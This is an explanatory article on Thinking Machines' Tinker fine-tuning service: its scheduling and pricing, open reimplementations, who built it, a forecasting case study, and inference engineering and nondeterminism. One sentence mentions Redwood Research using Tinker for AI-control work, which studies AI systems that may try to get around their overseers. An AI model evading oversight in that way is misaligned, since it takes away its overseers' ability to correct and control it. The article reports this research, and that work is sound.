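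Sending batches early works well in supervised learning, where the user has all the data from the start. The pool still applies the first update before it trains on the second batch, so the model learns the same thing sooner. In reinforcement learning, the updated model has to generate the next batch, so a script can either accept the gaps or train on answers from a slightly older version of the model and rely on the importance ratio to correct for the difference.

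Nous Research, which connected Tinker to its own reinforcement-learning software, Atropos, took the second approach and allowed answers up to three steps old. On grade-school mathematics problems, an 8-billion-weight Llama model reached its plateau, a reward of 0.9, in two minutes, compared with three minutes using Tinker's standard example script. The faster version cost about six cents more per run, and rewards over 50 steps were about the same.

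### What sharing costs the user

A step with one short example takes as long as a step with a full batch, because both last one clock cycle. Someone who rented a GPU for a small model could finish the one-example step much sooner. Thinking Machines admits this disadvantage, but it charges only for the computation each user causes, so users with small batches don't pay for the extra time. A badly timed script may likewise take three times as long as a well-timed one, but the bill should be the same.

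Tinker is also built to prioritize throughput, the total work done per hour, over latency, the time any one request takes. A sampling request that normally takes a minute can take much longer when the samplers are busy or the answers are long.

Programmers often guard against slow services by setting a time limit on each request and retrying when it runs out. On Tinker this can stop a run altogether. If a script cancels every sampling request after 60 seconds, and each request takes 90 when Tinker is busy, no request ever finishes, though the run would only have been slower without the limit. The script also keeps sending the same work to samplers that are already overloaded, which slows down other users too. Thinking Machines therefore tells users not to set such limits. Its client software already retries requests after temporary failures and detects those that are truly stuck, so a script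 should send all its sampling requests at once and wait.

### SkyRL tx and TuFT

The commands a script sends to Tinker are public, so other programmers can write a server that accepts them. A group at the University of California, Berkeley did so within a week of Tinker's release. Moritz and Griggs (2025) announced SkyRL tx on 6 October 2025 as an experimental open-source program for running a similar service on one's own hardware. It has four components:

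- The API server receives requests from users.
- The database records the models, checkpoints and requests, and doubles as the queue of work to be done.
- The engine takes requests from the queue and groups them into batches across users. Each engine handles one base model with many adapters.
- The worker holds the model and the optimizer's data, and carries out the forward and backward passes.

Tinker's functions return futures because requests wait in a separate queue, which lets the engine schedule each request later and combine it with other users' work.

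AI developers usually use one program for training and another for inference, and they copy the weights from the first to the second. Tinker offers both through one set of commands, which led Moritz and Griggs to think of a training system as an inference system that can also run a backward pass. A single engine for both would avoid the copying and could also remove the small numerical differences between training and inference.

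Using one engine for both training and inference has proved difficult in practice. A later release of SkyRL tx added the option of a separate inference engine, vLLM, which Moritz and Griggs recommended to people who depend on its specialized optimizations. *Loquetier* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2025) combined fine-tuning and inference for many adapters in one program. On inference-only tasks, its throughput was up to three times that of the best earlier system that combined the two. So a single engine can work, but that comparison doesn't show that it would beat an engine built only for inference.

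In February 2026 the Berkeley group made SkyRL, its larger training library, accept Tinker scripts without changes. Griggs, Moritz and Tang (2026) want Tinker's interface to become a common standard for training, as OpenAI's did for inference. Researchers now publish new training methods as code for whichever library they use, and moving the code to another can take days or weeks. A shared set of commands would remove most of that work and would also make it easier for Tinker's customers to leave.

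AgentScope's *TuFT* is a second open reimplementation. Its users install Thinking Machines' client software and point it at their TuFT server. The October 2026 version supports several adapters on each base model, custom loss functions and saved checkpoints, and includes instructions for running the server on rented GPUs.

These projects could copy Tinker's whole interface (the functions, their inputs and outputs, and the separation between training and sampling), but not the scheduling behind it. Thinking Machines' documentation describes the clock cycle, but not the size of a pool, how runs are assigned to pools, or how the machines combine several adapters within a cycle. Yu and colleagues complain that Tinker and SkyRL offer an interface without a concrete design for scheduling and sharing. That is a fair criticism of Tinker, but less so of SkyRL, because its code is public.

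SkyRL's history suggests that the system behind Tinker's interface takes longer to build than the interface itself. The first version of SkyRL tx could already serve many adapters, but SkyRL's backend for very large models, based on Nvidia's Megatron library, did not let several users share a base model until May 2026. With that code change, *Multi-LoRA Megatron + Tinker API* (erictang000, 2026), the backend keeps a copy of each user's adapter and optimizer data in ordinary computer memory. Support for several adapters appeared in the July release notes (SkyRL, 2026), nine months after the first copy of the interface.

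### How much sharing saves

Several groups have measured the savings on systems similar to Tinker, but no published test measures them on Tinker itself. These systems share a base model in one of two ways. Some swap adapters, keeping the base model loaded and training one adapter at a time. Others batch adapters, running several users' examples through the base model in a single pass.

*MinT* uses swapping. It argues that a reinforcement-learning request usually contains enough tokens to fill the GPUs on its own, so the gain comes from letting one run train while another is sampling or scoring. Three runs on the 4-billion-weight model took 3,081 seconds one after another and 1,736 seconds together, which is 1.77 times as fast. On the 30-billion-weight model, running them together was 1.45 times as fast. Peak memory didn't rise in either case.

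The startup Trajectory tested SkyRL with up to eight runs at once, according to a MarkTechPost article that gmagazine reposted. Each run trained a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model to solve mathematics problems with a calculator. All eight finished in 5,433 seconds, 2.81 times as fast as running them one after another, and reached the same accuracy. This is a large gain for the provider, but each user's run is slower. The average step took 500 seconds instead of 191, about 2.6 times as long, mostly because the runs competed for the samplers.

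Yu and colleagues report the largest savings in reinforcement learning. Their system batches adapters when writing answers and trains them one at a time. Ten copies of the Wikipedia task on a 14-billion-weight model took 3.7 hours, against 24.5 hours for single runs with separate chips for training and writing, which gives their headline figure of 85 percent less time. Single runs that used the same chips for both jobs took 12.7 hours, so the saving against those was 71 percent. That is probably the fairer comparison, although it assumes that switching between the two jobs takes no time. They found that most of the benefit came from the first four simultaneous runs, after which the runs increasingly competed for memory and for their turn to train.

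One of their results suggests that working in lock-step slows training. When all ten runs had to wait for one another before each update, the 14-billion-weight model took 16.2 hours, longer than single runs on shared chips. In a mixed group of three tasks, the quickest took 23 seconds to generate answers and then waited another 60. Tinker's clock cycles shouldn't cause this problem, because a user whose answers take a long time misses some cycles while other users continue.

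Batching can itself reduce throughput, as Li, Saha and colleagues (2026) show in *tLoRA* with three supervised training jobs on an 8-billion-weight Llama model. Jobs 1 and 3 had a combined throughput of 1.83 when run separately and 2.36 when batched, but batching jobs 1 and 2 lowered their total. Jobs with different ranks and batch sizes can delay each other, and spreading them over several machines adds communication. An earlier system that grouped jobs whenever they fitted into memory was often slower than training each one alone. Li and colleagues instead pair jobs that need a lot of computing with jobs that leave capacity unused, and report 1.2 to 1.8 times the throughput. They ran small tests on 12 GPUs, but their main results come from a simulated 128-GPU cluster.

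Lin, Fu and colleagues (2025) found in *LobRA* that joint fine-tuning that carefully balances long and short texts used 45 to 61 percent less GPU time, enough to do 1.8 to 2.5 times as much training on the same hardware. *PLoRA* reports up to 12.8 times the throughput, but that is the best case over many models and settings. A provider that shares its GPUs well can probably do two or three times as much work with them, and more if its customers' runs would otherwise spend most of their time waiting.

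It isn't clear whether Tinker uses swapping or batching. Thinking Machines calls the pool "time-shared", which suggests swapping, but it also says that sharing makes small batches efficient, which fits batching better. If Tinker does batch adapters, its unpublished rules for assigning runs to pools are especially important, because the results from Li and colleagues suggest that a bad grouping could cancel the gain.

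### What users pay

People who rent GPUs by the hour pay for idle time. Sun, Zhang and colleagues, who built a service like Tinker for models that control robots, argue in *JoyNexus* (2026) that hourly prices make short or irregular jobs expensive for customers and wasteful for providers. Thinking Machines charges by the token, which makes it responsible for keeping the GPUs busy.

Thinking Machines' *Models & Pricing* lists three prices for each model: one for reading a prompt ("prefill"), one for generating text and one for training. These are some of the prices from October 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

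| Model | Total weights | Weights used per token | Prefill | Sampling | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 0.195 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 4 billion | 4 billion | 0.33 | 1.005 | 0.737 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 117 billion | 5 billion | 0.33 | 0.84 | 0.737 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 27 billion | 0.6975 | 5.595 | 4.103 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 2.205 | 5.49 | 4.84 |

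One step of reinforcement learning on Qwen3-8B, with 200-token prompts and 128 answers of 256 tokens each, costs about 5 cents. Reading the prompts costs half a cent, writing the answers 2 cents, and training on both 2.6 cents. A thousand such steps cost about $50. With Kimi K2.6, which has 125 times as many weights, they cost about $519, or roughly ten times as much.

Kimi is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its weights for each token, and Thinking Machines prices such models by the weights they use. This makes sense for a shared service because the computation for a token depends on those weights. The memory for the other weights costs the same however many people are training, so a provider can divide that cost among many users of one copy. A single customer renting GPUs for Kimi K2.6 would have to pay for enough memory to hold all of its trillion weights.

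However, the rule explains only part of the price list. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.5-4B use similar numbers of weights per token and have the same training price, but Qwen3-8B uses more and costs less. Across the models with standard context lengths, the training price per billion weights used varies about sevenfold. Demand, the model's age and how efficiently the company can run it may also affect the price.

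Other prices also affect how people should write their scripts. Prompt tokens the sampler has recently processed usually cost a fifth of the normal price or less, which helps in reinforcement learning, where the model answers each prompt many times. Longer texts cost more in training but not in sampling. Raising Kimi K2.6's limit from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens more than triples its training price. A forward pass alone costs as much as a forward and backward pass together, so a custom loss function that needs an extra forward pass would double the training bill, although it increases computation by only about half.

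Whether Tinker is cheaper than renting a GPU depends on how busy the customer could keep it. In *Tinker Model Pricing*, Huynh (2026) considers Tinker good value for occasional experiments and large mixture-of-experts models, but two to four times as expensive as plain GPU time for small models. Huynh was writing for Beam, which sells GPU time and so has an interest in the comparison. If the estimate is right and assumes a GPU that is never idle, renting a GPU for a small model is cheaper when it is busy more than a quarter to a half of the time. The single runs that Yu and colleagues measured used their chips only 7 to 42 percent of the time, so many people who train small models with reinforcement learning would save little by renting, and some would pay more.

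## Joshua Gross and the building of Tinker

Joshua Gross, an engineer at Thinking Machines, very likely had a leading part in creating Tinker, which the company released less than eight months after its launch. Several news articles from April 2026 credit the product to him, but other people worked on it too, and the public evidence doesn't show how they divided the work.

### Gross before Tinker

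Gross worked at OpenAI and Meta before he joined Thinking Machines, according to The Next Web and Ziyauddin, so his 2026 move to Meta was a return. Neither article gives dates, job titles or projects for the earlier jobs. By Weights & Biases' count, nearly three quarters of the founding team had worked at OpenAI.

Gross was a founding member of the technical staff at Thinking Machines, according to both Infinity Compliance and TrueUp. Many AI companies call almost all their researchers and engineers "member of technical staff", whatever their seniority, so the title gives little idea of what he did. Ziyauddin overstates his role by saying he co-founded the startup.

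The company's job openings are more informative about how people worked there. In July 2025, less than three months before Tinker came out, Thinking Machines Lab was looking for people in product, core infrastructure and machine learning. It expected product staff to build prototypes, design the interface and help decide what the product should be. Infrastructure staff would keep large computing clusters running under heavy load. Tinker needed all three kinds of work. At a company with a few dozen employees, one engineer could easily have worked on most of it, but would have found it much harder to do most of it alone.

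### "Zero-to-one"

Business Insider reported that Gross built and shipped Tinker from "zero-to-one", startup jargon for taking a product from nothing to a usable first version. The phrase is probably his own, since it is more typical of a LinkedIn profile than a news story, and the date of his move to Meta also comes from his profile. But the articles that repeated the story don't quote him, so they don't confirm that the wording is his.

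"Zero-to-one" describes how far the product came, so either a sole programmer or the leader of a team of ten could use the phrase. Some retellings dropped that ambiguity almost immediately. On 16 April, the e-commerce newsletter Shopifreaks called Gross "the engineer who built" Tinker "from scratch" in *Meta has now poached five founding members from Mira Murati's Thinking Machines* (2026). "From scratch" is a fair paraphrase of "zero-to-one", but "the engineer" implies that he built Tinker alone. Five days later, The Next Web wrote that he had joined Meta "after building Tinker", which gives much the same impression.

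Other writers were more careful. Ziyauddin wrote on the same day as Shopifreaks that Gross "contributed to building" the core product. TechStory called him "instrumental in building" it, though its heading called him "The Fifth Founder". Infinity Compliance mentioned both Gross and Tinker but didn't connect them.

All these versions seem to go back to Business Insider, and their differences probably come from how each writer paraphrased the same claim. The cautious versions are therefore no better evidence that a team built Tinker than the bold ones are that Gross built it alone.

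### Who else worked on Tinker

The best evidence that Gross shared the work comes from a colleague, Rafael Rafailov, who says that he helped build Tinker "from the ground up". Stanford IRIS Lab's *Lab Members* lists Rafailov as a member of technical staff at Thinking Machines. Rafailov is also describing his own work, so his claim deserves the same caution as Gross's. But the two claims are compatible, and if Rafailov's is true, Gross did not build Tinker alone.

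Two other colleagues, Devendra Chaplot and Rowan Zellers, presented Tinker's features in public. This is weaker evidence that they helped build it, because people often present what others have built, although companies usually choose presenters who know the work well.

The Tinker Cookbook, the public library of training code, has contributors whose work is easier to trace. Exceeds AI, which publishes summaries of programmers' contributions, describes several pieces of work by one of them, Kenny:

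- tools that record what a training script is doing and where it spends its time
- a setting that lets users switch between loss functions for reinforcement learning, such as PPO and importance sampling
- a program for managing several experiments at once
- a way for users to add their own renderers and tokenizers (programs that split text into tokens).

Another contributor, with the username joschu, worked on the Cookbook in December 2025. This is almost certainly John Schulman, the company's chief scientist, who uses the same name for his personal website. According to Exceeds AI, that month's changes included an option to remove a Qwen3 model's earlier reasoning from the conversation before it answers again.

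These contributions show that several people worked on the code around Tinker, but they don't establish who built the service. The Cookbook runs on the user's computer, while the scheduler, the training code and the samplers run on the company's machines, and their code isn't public. The changes for which Exceeds AI gives dates also came after the release. But a software directory's entry, *Tinker Cookbook*, dates the project itself to 14 July 2025, eleven weeks before the release. Some version of Tinker's commands probably existed by then, because the Cookbook's example code needs them to run.

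Research also shaped Tinker, which offers only LoRA. The main evidence that LoRA is good enough came from experiments by Schulman and others in *LoRA Without Regret*. The basic interface wasn't entirely new. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes the company's aim as giving everyone the post-training API that leading AI companies already use internally. Gross may have built the first version, but the idea and the training methods didn't necessarily come from him.

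Thinking Machines Lab named no individual builder when it announced Tinker, and its recommended citation lists the company as the author. Companies commonly do this, so the omission isn't evidence against Gross's role. A list of job openings from late 2025 includes a research engineer for Tinker's "developer experience", posted on 23 November. The company was hiring specifically for Tinker by then, but the listing doesn't show how many people had worked on it before its release.

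The open copies of Tinker give a rough idea of how much of it one person might have built. The Berkeley group behind SkyRL tx copied the interface in days but took months to let several users share its largest models. One good engineer could plausibly have built a first working version of the interface, but a service that schedules many users' runs on large models and recovers when machines fail is a much bigger job.

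The evidence best fits a narrower version of Gross's claim, that he led or drove the engineering that turned Tinker from an idea into a released product. His job leading engineering teams at Meta is consistent with this, although Meta could have hired him for other experience. The evidence doesn't support calling him "the engineer who built Tinker" or crediting him with any particular part of it, such as the scheduler or the four main functions.

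### The private beta

Thinking Machines announced Tinker on 1 October 2025, according to Wikipedia. Users had to join a waiting list, and the service was free at first, with charges due to start within weeks. It launched with 14 text-only models from the Qwen and Llama families. One was a Qwen mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion weights, of which it uses 22 billion for each token.

The company believed that few people fine-tuned models because no existing service was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough, not because custom models had little value. Tinker's first users were a weak test of that belief, because most were AI researchers who already knew how to post-train a model and wanted to avoid the cost and trouble of running GPUs. According to *One Year of Tinker*, their demands led the company to concentrate on scheduling, allocating machines and recovering from failures.

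Four groups had used Tinker before the announcement:

- Princeton's Goedel team trained models to prove mathematical theorems.
- The Rotskoff group at Stanford fine-tuned a model for reasoning about chemistry.
- Berkeley's SkyRL group experimented with its own reinforcement-learning loop, in which several agents used tools over many turns. The loop could train on answers from slightly older versions of the model.
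- Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety, trained the 32-billion-weight Qwen3 model with reinforcement learning on difficult tasks in AI control. That field studies how to use an AI system safely even if it may be trying to get around its overseers.

Thinking Machines Lab gave no results for these projects, so the projects show what people wanted to do with Tinker more than how well it worked. The Berkeley experiment illustrates why the company exposed the training loop. Early access probably also helped the same group copy the interface so quickly.

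On 7 November Thinking Machines Lab asked users to submit projects for its blog. It wanted clear comparisons and examples of raw output, preferably with the code, and said it valued careful work over novelty. Its suggestions included using Tinker to repeat published research, building new datasets and training environments, and writing simpler tools for people with less experience.

The company also suggested that someone write a clean version of Tinker's training API to run on their own hardware. Tinker was its only product, and the Berkeley group had started copying the interface a month earlier. The company probably invited copies because it expected customers to pay for its GPUs and the system that runs them, not for the commands. If more researchers used those commands, more would have code that already ran on Tinker. A shared interface also makes it easier for customers to leave, so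 the invitation suggests the company had some confidence that others couldn't easily match the service behind it.

### General availability

In December 2025 Thinking Machines Lab dropped Tinker's waiting list, so anyone could sign up. It also added Kimi K2 Thinking, a trillion-weight model that Moonshot AI designed for long chains of reasoning and tool use. Kimi was more than four times as large as the 235-billion-weight Qwen model from the launch.

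The same update made it easier to use a model outside the training script. Programs written to request text through OpenAI's API could now send similar requests to Tinker, with the path of the user's saved weights in place of a model name. This worked even while the model was still training, so a user could check its progress with an existing testing tool. The change applied only to generating text; training still required Tinker's own functions.

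Tinker also began to accept images, through two Qwen3-VL models with 30 billion and 235 billion weights. Users could combine pictures and text in the same input, such as a photograph followed by the question "What is this?", and train the models on these inputs with supervised or reinforcement learning.

To demonstrate the new feature, the company fine-tuned the larger Qwen3-VL model to classify images from four standard datasets and compared the results with those of DINOv2-base, a Meta model that processes only images. Qwen3-VL is a language model, so it answered with the name of a class, such as "sunflower". DINOv2 turns an image into numbers, so the company added a final layer that gives a probability for each class. The company trained both models with LoRA and varied the number of labeled images per class, starting from one, because many practical projects have few labeled images.

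Qwen3-VL did better than DINOv2 when labeled pictures were scarce. Its accuracy was reasonable with one picture per class and improved with more. The company says this is because Qwen3-VL is bigger and has already learned what words such as "golden retriever" mean.

That explanation is convincing, but it also makes the comparison rather uneven. DINOv2-base has about 86 million weights, so Qwen3-VL is roughly 2,700 times as large. DINOv2's new layer also starts untrained and has to learn what a sunflower looks like from one photograph. Qwen3-VL could probably name many of the pictures before fine-tuning, and the test doesn't separate that existing knowledge from what fine-tuning added, because it starts at one example per class. The result is still useful to someone who wants a working classifier and has only a few labeled pictures. With thousands of labeled pictures, the smaller model could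 be the better choice, since it is far cheaper to run.

### Mantic's forecasting model

Mantic, which builds AI systems for forecasting world events, had used Tinker since its launch. Scott Jeen and Matthew Aitchison of Mantic describe the results in Thinking Machines Lab's *Training LLMs to Predict World Events (Guest Post with Mantic)*, published on 19 March 2026.

Mantic forecasts events in politics, business and technology, where there is often too little data for ordinary statistical methods. Its research agents collect relevant information, then a language model reasons about it and gives a probability. Using general-purpose models for the second step, Mantic had already beaten most of the professional forecasters in the fall 2025 Metaculus Cup, a major forecasting tournament. Jeen and Aitchison wanted to know whether a model trained specifically for forecasting would do better.

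They chose OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and trained it with reinforcement learning on about 10,000 questions of the form "Will this event occur before this date?" The reward rose with the probability the model gave to what actually happened. This also teaches the model how confident to be, unlike a reward based only on whether the answer is right. A wrong answer given 90 percent probability gets a lower reward than one given 60 percent.

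They tested the model on questions from a Metaculus tournament for AI systems, held in the second quarter of 2025. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates its baseline score as

score = 100 × (1 + log₂ p)

where p is the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Someone who always answers 50 percent scores 0, and someone who is always certain and right scores 100. Confident mistakes can push the score far below zero. Working backwards from an average score gives a typical value of p (the geometric mean across the questions):

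| Forecast | Average score | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50 percent | 0 | 50 percent |
| Always 18.8 percent for "yes" | 22.3 | 58 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b before training | 38.6 | 65 percent |
| gpt-oss-120b after training | 45.8 | 69 percent |

The 18.8 percent is the share of equivalent questions whose answer was "yes" in the previous quarter's tournament. It is a better starting point than 50 percent because most events in such questions don't happen. Training raised the model's lead over this simple rule from 16.3 points to 23.5, an increase of 44 percent.

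The trained model did slightly better than the best general-purpose models in the comparison. It gained more from training when it also received the information that the research agents had collected. The best combination of models that Jeen and Aitchison found beat every model on its own, with the trained model and xAI's Grok 4 contributing the most. The trained model was about as accurate as the leading models but made different mistakes, and averaging forecasts can cancel out mistakes that the models don't share.

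For Mantic, this may be more valuable than the small lead. The comparison covers one quarter of one tournament, so a slight difference between models could easily be luck. The improvement over the untrained gpt-oss-120b is better evidence that the training worked, because it comes from two versions of the same model answering the same questions. Both companies had a commercial interest in a good result. Thinking Machines later added a recipe for training forecasters to the Cookbook, so other users can try the approach on their own questions.

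## Yinghai Lu and the engineering of inference

Yinghai Lu's earliest published work is about making trained models run quickly and cheaply on real hardware, which is the goal of inference engineering. In machine learning, "inference" means running a trained model for any purpose, including labeling a photo of a cat. Press coverage of Lu's move to Meta described him as a specialist in chatbot reasoning systems, probably because reporters took "inference" in its everyday sense of drawing a conclusion from evidence. There is some overlap between the two fields, because "reasoning models" write out long chains of steps before they answer and therefore need far more inference than other models.

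### Reading the prompt and writing the answer

A language model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt together. In the second, called decoding, it generates the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. A 500-token answer therefore takes about 500 passes through the model, while even a long prompt may need only one.

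Each attention layer uses a key and a value for every earlier token. The key helps determine how much the token matters, and the value is the information the token contributes. Keys and values don't change once the model has computed them, so the server stores them in a key-value cache. Without the cache, the model would have to process the whole text again for every new token.

### Why memory speed limits generation

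Reading the weights from memory takes time, which makes small training batches inefficient and also limits how fast a model can generate text. A model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each takes up 16 GB. Nvidia's H100, a widely used GPU with 80 GB of memory, can read at most 3.35 terabytes per second, so reading all the weights once takes about 4.8 milliseconds. Generating a single sequence requires reading them once per token, so its speed can't exceed about 210 tokens per second, however fast the GPU calculates.

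The calculations take very little of that time. Each token requires about one multiplication and one addition per weight, or 16 billion operations. The H100 can do up to 989 trillion such operations per second with 16-bit numbers, so it needs about 0.016 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are idle for the rest of the 4.8 milliseconds, which is over 99 percent of the time.

Prefill makes much better use of the GPU because the GPU reads the weights once for the whole prompt. A 1,000-token prompt takes at least 16 milliseconds of calculation, which is longer than it takes to read the weights, so calculation limits the speed. Generating a 1,000-token answer takes at least 4.8 seconds, about 300 times as long.

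A server can narrow this gap by generating many answers at once. If 64 sequences share each reading of the model's weights, the GPU produces 64 tokens every 4.8 milliseconds, or about 13,400 per second, and each user still gets 210 per second. The arithmetic for 64 tokens takes only a millisecond, so it wouldn't become the limit until the batch reached nearly 300 sequences. This is why providers don't charge 300 times as much to generate a token as to read one. On Tinker's October 2026 price list, generating a token with Qwen3-8B costs about three times as much.

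*First-Generation Inference Accelerator Deployment at Facebook* (Anderson, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the same limit in an older kind of language model, which Facebook used to classify text. For each weight read from memory, the hardware performed roughly as many operations as there were tokens in the batch. Facebook usually processed one sentence of 20 to 70 tokens at a time, too few to keep the hardware busy, so memory speed was the limit.

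Quantization also speeds up decoding by storing the weights with fewer bits. At one byte per weight, the 8-billion-weight model takes up 8 GB, and the limit for one sequence doubles to about 420 tokens per second. The weights are less precise, so engineers have to check how much accuracy the model loses.

### What limits the batch

Larger batches would always be better if the weights were all that the GPU had to store. But every sequence also needs its own key-value cache. Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights has 32 layers, each with 8 key-value heads, and each head stores a key and a value of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, one token takes up

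2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB

That is small for one token, but a sequence of 8,192 tokens takes 1 GiB. A batch of 64 such sequences needs 64 GiB, or about 69 GB. With the 16 GB of weights, the total is 85 GB, more than the H100's 80 GB.

A smaller batch fits, but it still runs much more slowly than a batch of short sequences. For every new token, the GPU has to read that sequence's entire cache, and unlike the weights, the caches of unrelated sequences can't be shared:

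| Batch | Data read per step | Time per step | Tokens per second for each sequence | Tokens per second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 short sequence | 16 GB | 4.8 ms | 210 | 210 |
| 64 short sequences | 16 GB | 4.8 ms | 210 | 13,400 |
| 48 sequences of 8,192 tokens | 68 GB | 20.2 ms | 50 | 2,400 |

(The first two rows leave out the cache, which is small for short sequences. All the figures are upper limits, since real servers don't reach the full memory speed.)

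Much of inference engineering is about managing this cache. Model designers can shrink it by having attention heads share keys and values. In Llama 3.1, every four of the 32 heads share one set, which makes the cache a quarter of the size it would otherwise be. An inference program such as the open-source vLLM divides the cache into small blocks, so it doesn't have to reserve space for the longest possible answer. When several answers start from the same prompt, as in reinforcement learning, the server can store the prompt's keys and values once for all of them.

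### Why a training service needs good inference

In reinforcement learning, the model has to write its answers before it can learn from them, and writing can easily take longer than learning. Suppose the same model writes 64 answers of 4,096 tokens each on one H100. The caches grow as the answers do, so a step takes about 9.9 milliseconds on average, and writing all the answers takes 41 seconds. Training on them with LoRA takes about 32 billion operations per token, half for the forward pass and half for the backward pass, which comes to 8.5 seconds at the GPU's top speed. Writing would take 83 percent of the total time. Training also falls well short of top speed in practice, so the real share may be lower, but a service with slow sampling would clearly have slow reinforcement learning.

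Answers of different lengths make the problem worse. If 63 of the 64 answers end after 1,000 tokens and the last one runs to 4,096, the GPU generates the first 1,000 tokens of every answer in about 6 seconds. It then spends another 15 seconds finishing the last answer at just over 200 tokens per second. A service with many users can process other people's requests during that time.

The sampler also has to assign each token the same probability as the trainer does. Suppose the trainer calculates a probability of 10 percent for a token, but the sampler, which calculates slightly differently, gets 12 percent. In 1,000 attempts the token appears about 120 times instead of 100, so it has 20 percent too much influence on the update. Multiplying each appearance by the importance ratio, 10/12, restores the right total. Without that correction, the script treats the answers as if the trainer's version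 of the model had written them, which biases the update.

Real differences are usually much smaller than this, but they are hard to avoid. The sampler and the trainer are often separate programs. Even within one program, the trainer processes a finished answer all at once, while the sampler wrote it token by token using the cache. Both use the same weights and should get the same probabilities, but they add up the numbers in a different order, so their results differ slightly. A quantized sampler would differ from the trainer even more, so an engineer can't just choose the fastest sampler.

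### Why the same prompt gets different answers

The company's best-known public work on this problem is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab published in September 2025. When users set a model's "temperature" to zero, it chooses the most probable token every time, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. The paper starts from the observation that in practice it often doesn't.

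Part of the explanation is that computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000. Adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. GPUs keep more digits, but they have the same problem. In an extreme example from the study, adding the same eight numbers in different orders gave 102 different results.

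Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change between two identical requests. A common theory was that a GPU's cores finish at unpredictable times and the GPU adds their results in order of arrival. He tested this by multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, and the results were identical to the last bit. Some GPU operations do add results in order of arrival, but a language model's forward pass normally contains none of them.

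The order of the additions changes with the batch size. When a batch has many rows, each core can add up a whole row. When it has only a few, some cores would be idle, so the software splits each row among several cores and combines their partial sums. This is faster but changes the order of the additions. A busy server puts a user's request into a large batch and a quiet server into a small one, so the answer can depend on how many other people are using the server. No information passes between users, but each sees small changes in the rounding that look random.

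To measure the effect, He sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights, at temperature zero, and collected 1,000 tokens each time. There were 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. They diverged at the next token, where 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and the other 8 as "New York City".

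At temperature zero, a rounding error changes the answer only when the two most probable tokens are almost tied. Such ties are rare at any one position, but a long answer has many positions, so it is much more likely to diverge than a short one. After the first difference, the model is continuing a different text.

### Making the results identical

The solution is to keep the order of addition the same for every batch size, a property called batch invariance. He and his colleagues rewrote the three operations that add up long lists of numbers: matrix multiplication, attention, and a step that rescales each token's numbers to a standard size. For matrix multiplication, they used one fixed procedure for every batch. This was about 20 percent slower than Nvidia's software, which picks the fastest procedure for each size.

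Attention was harder because, with only a few sequences in the batch, the GPU has to divide each long cache among its cores to work efficiently. Inference programs usually set the number of parts first and divide the cache evenly, so a cache of 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250. At another time the server might use a different number of parts, which would change the order of addition. The study fixes the size of the parts instead. With a size of 256, the same cache always becomes three parts of 256 tokens and one of 232, regardless of what else is running.

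Attention also has to give the same result whether the model reads a text all at once or in pieces. Suppose the program works in blocks of 32 tokens, and 80 of a text's 128 tokens are already in the cache. Handling the cached tokens and the 48 new ones separately takes five blocks, three for the first group and two for the second, while handling the whole text at once takes four. The study avoids this mismatch by adding the new keys and values to the cache before attention runs, so the blocks are always the same. This lets the trainer's single pass over an answer match the sampler's many short steps.

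With these changes, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but they took longer to generate. On one GPU, an 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model took 26 seconds to write 1,000 answers of about 100 tokens with vLLM's normal settings. The first deterministic version took 55 seconds, and a better attention program reduced that to 42, which is 62 percent longer than normal. He and his colleagues had put little work into speed, so these times are a poor guide to how much a finished system would slow down.

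They then used the method in reinforcement learning, training a Qwen2.5-VL model to solve mathematics problems with answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They compared three runs:

- With different calculations in the sampler and trainer and no correction, the reward collapsed partway through. At about the same time, around step 318, the gap between sampler and trainer shot up.
- With the importance ratio as a correction, training went smoothly. The gap, measured as KL divergence (which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical), stayed near 0.001 with occasional spikes.
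- With identical calculations, the gap was exactly zero and training also went smoothly, without any correction.

Even a KL divergence of 0.001 between the sampler and the trainer can matter over a long answer. If the figure is an average per token, as such figures usually are, it adds up to about 4.1 over 4,096 tokens. The sampler's probability for its own complete answer would then typically be about 60 times the trainer's. Tinker's built-in loss functions avoid such extreme values by applying the importance ratio to each token separately.

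The experiment is good evidence that ignoring the mismatch can ruin a run, though three runs on one task can't show how often a run without correction would fail. It is weaker evidence that anyone needs to remove the mismatch completely, since the importance ratio also kept training stable and didn't slow down the sampler. The correction is probably the better choice for most people who train models. But exact agreement is very useful for finding mistakes, because any difference between the sampler and trainer then means that something is wrong. If they normally differ a little, a programming error that makes them differ slightly more is easy to miss.

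### Later work on the problem

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) appeared less than two weeks after the study. It describes a deterministic mode for SGLang, an open-source inference program that competes with vLLM. The mode builds on the operations that He and his colleagues had published, so researchers who already used SGLang could get repeatable results without writing those operations themselves.

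Batch size is only one of the causes. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a NeurIPS 2025 paper, found that the number of GPUs and their version can also change a model's answers significantly. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, because a tiny rounding difference early on can lead to a different chain of thought and sometimes a different final answer. Two research groups that test the same model on different machines may get different scores, so a small lead on a benchmark may mean very little.

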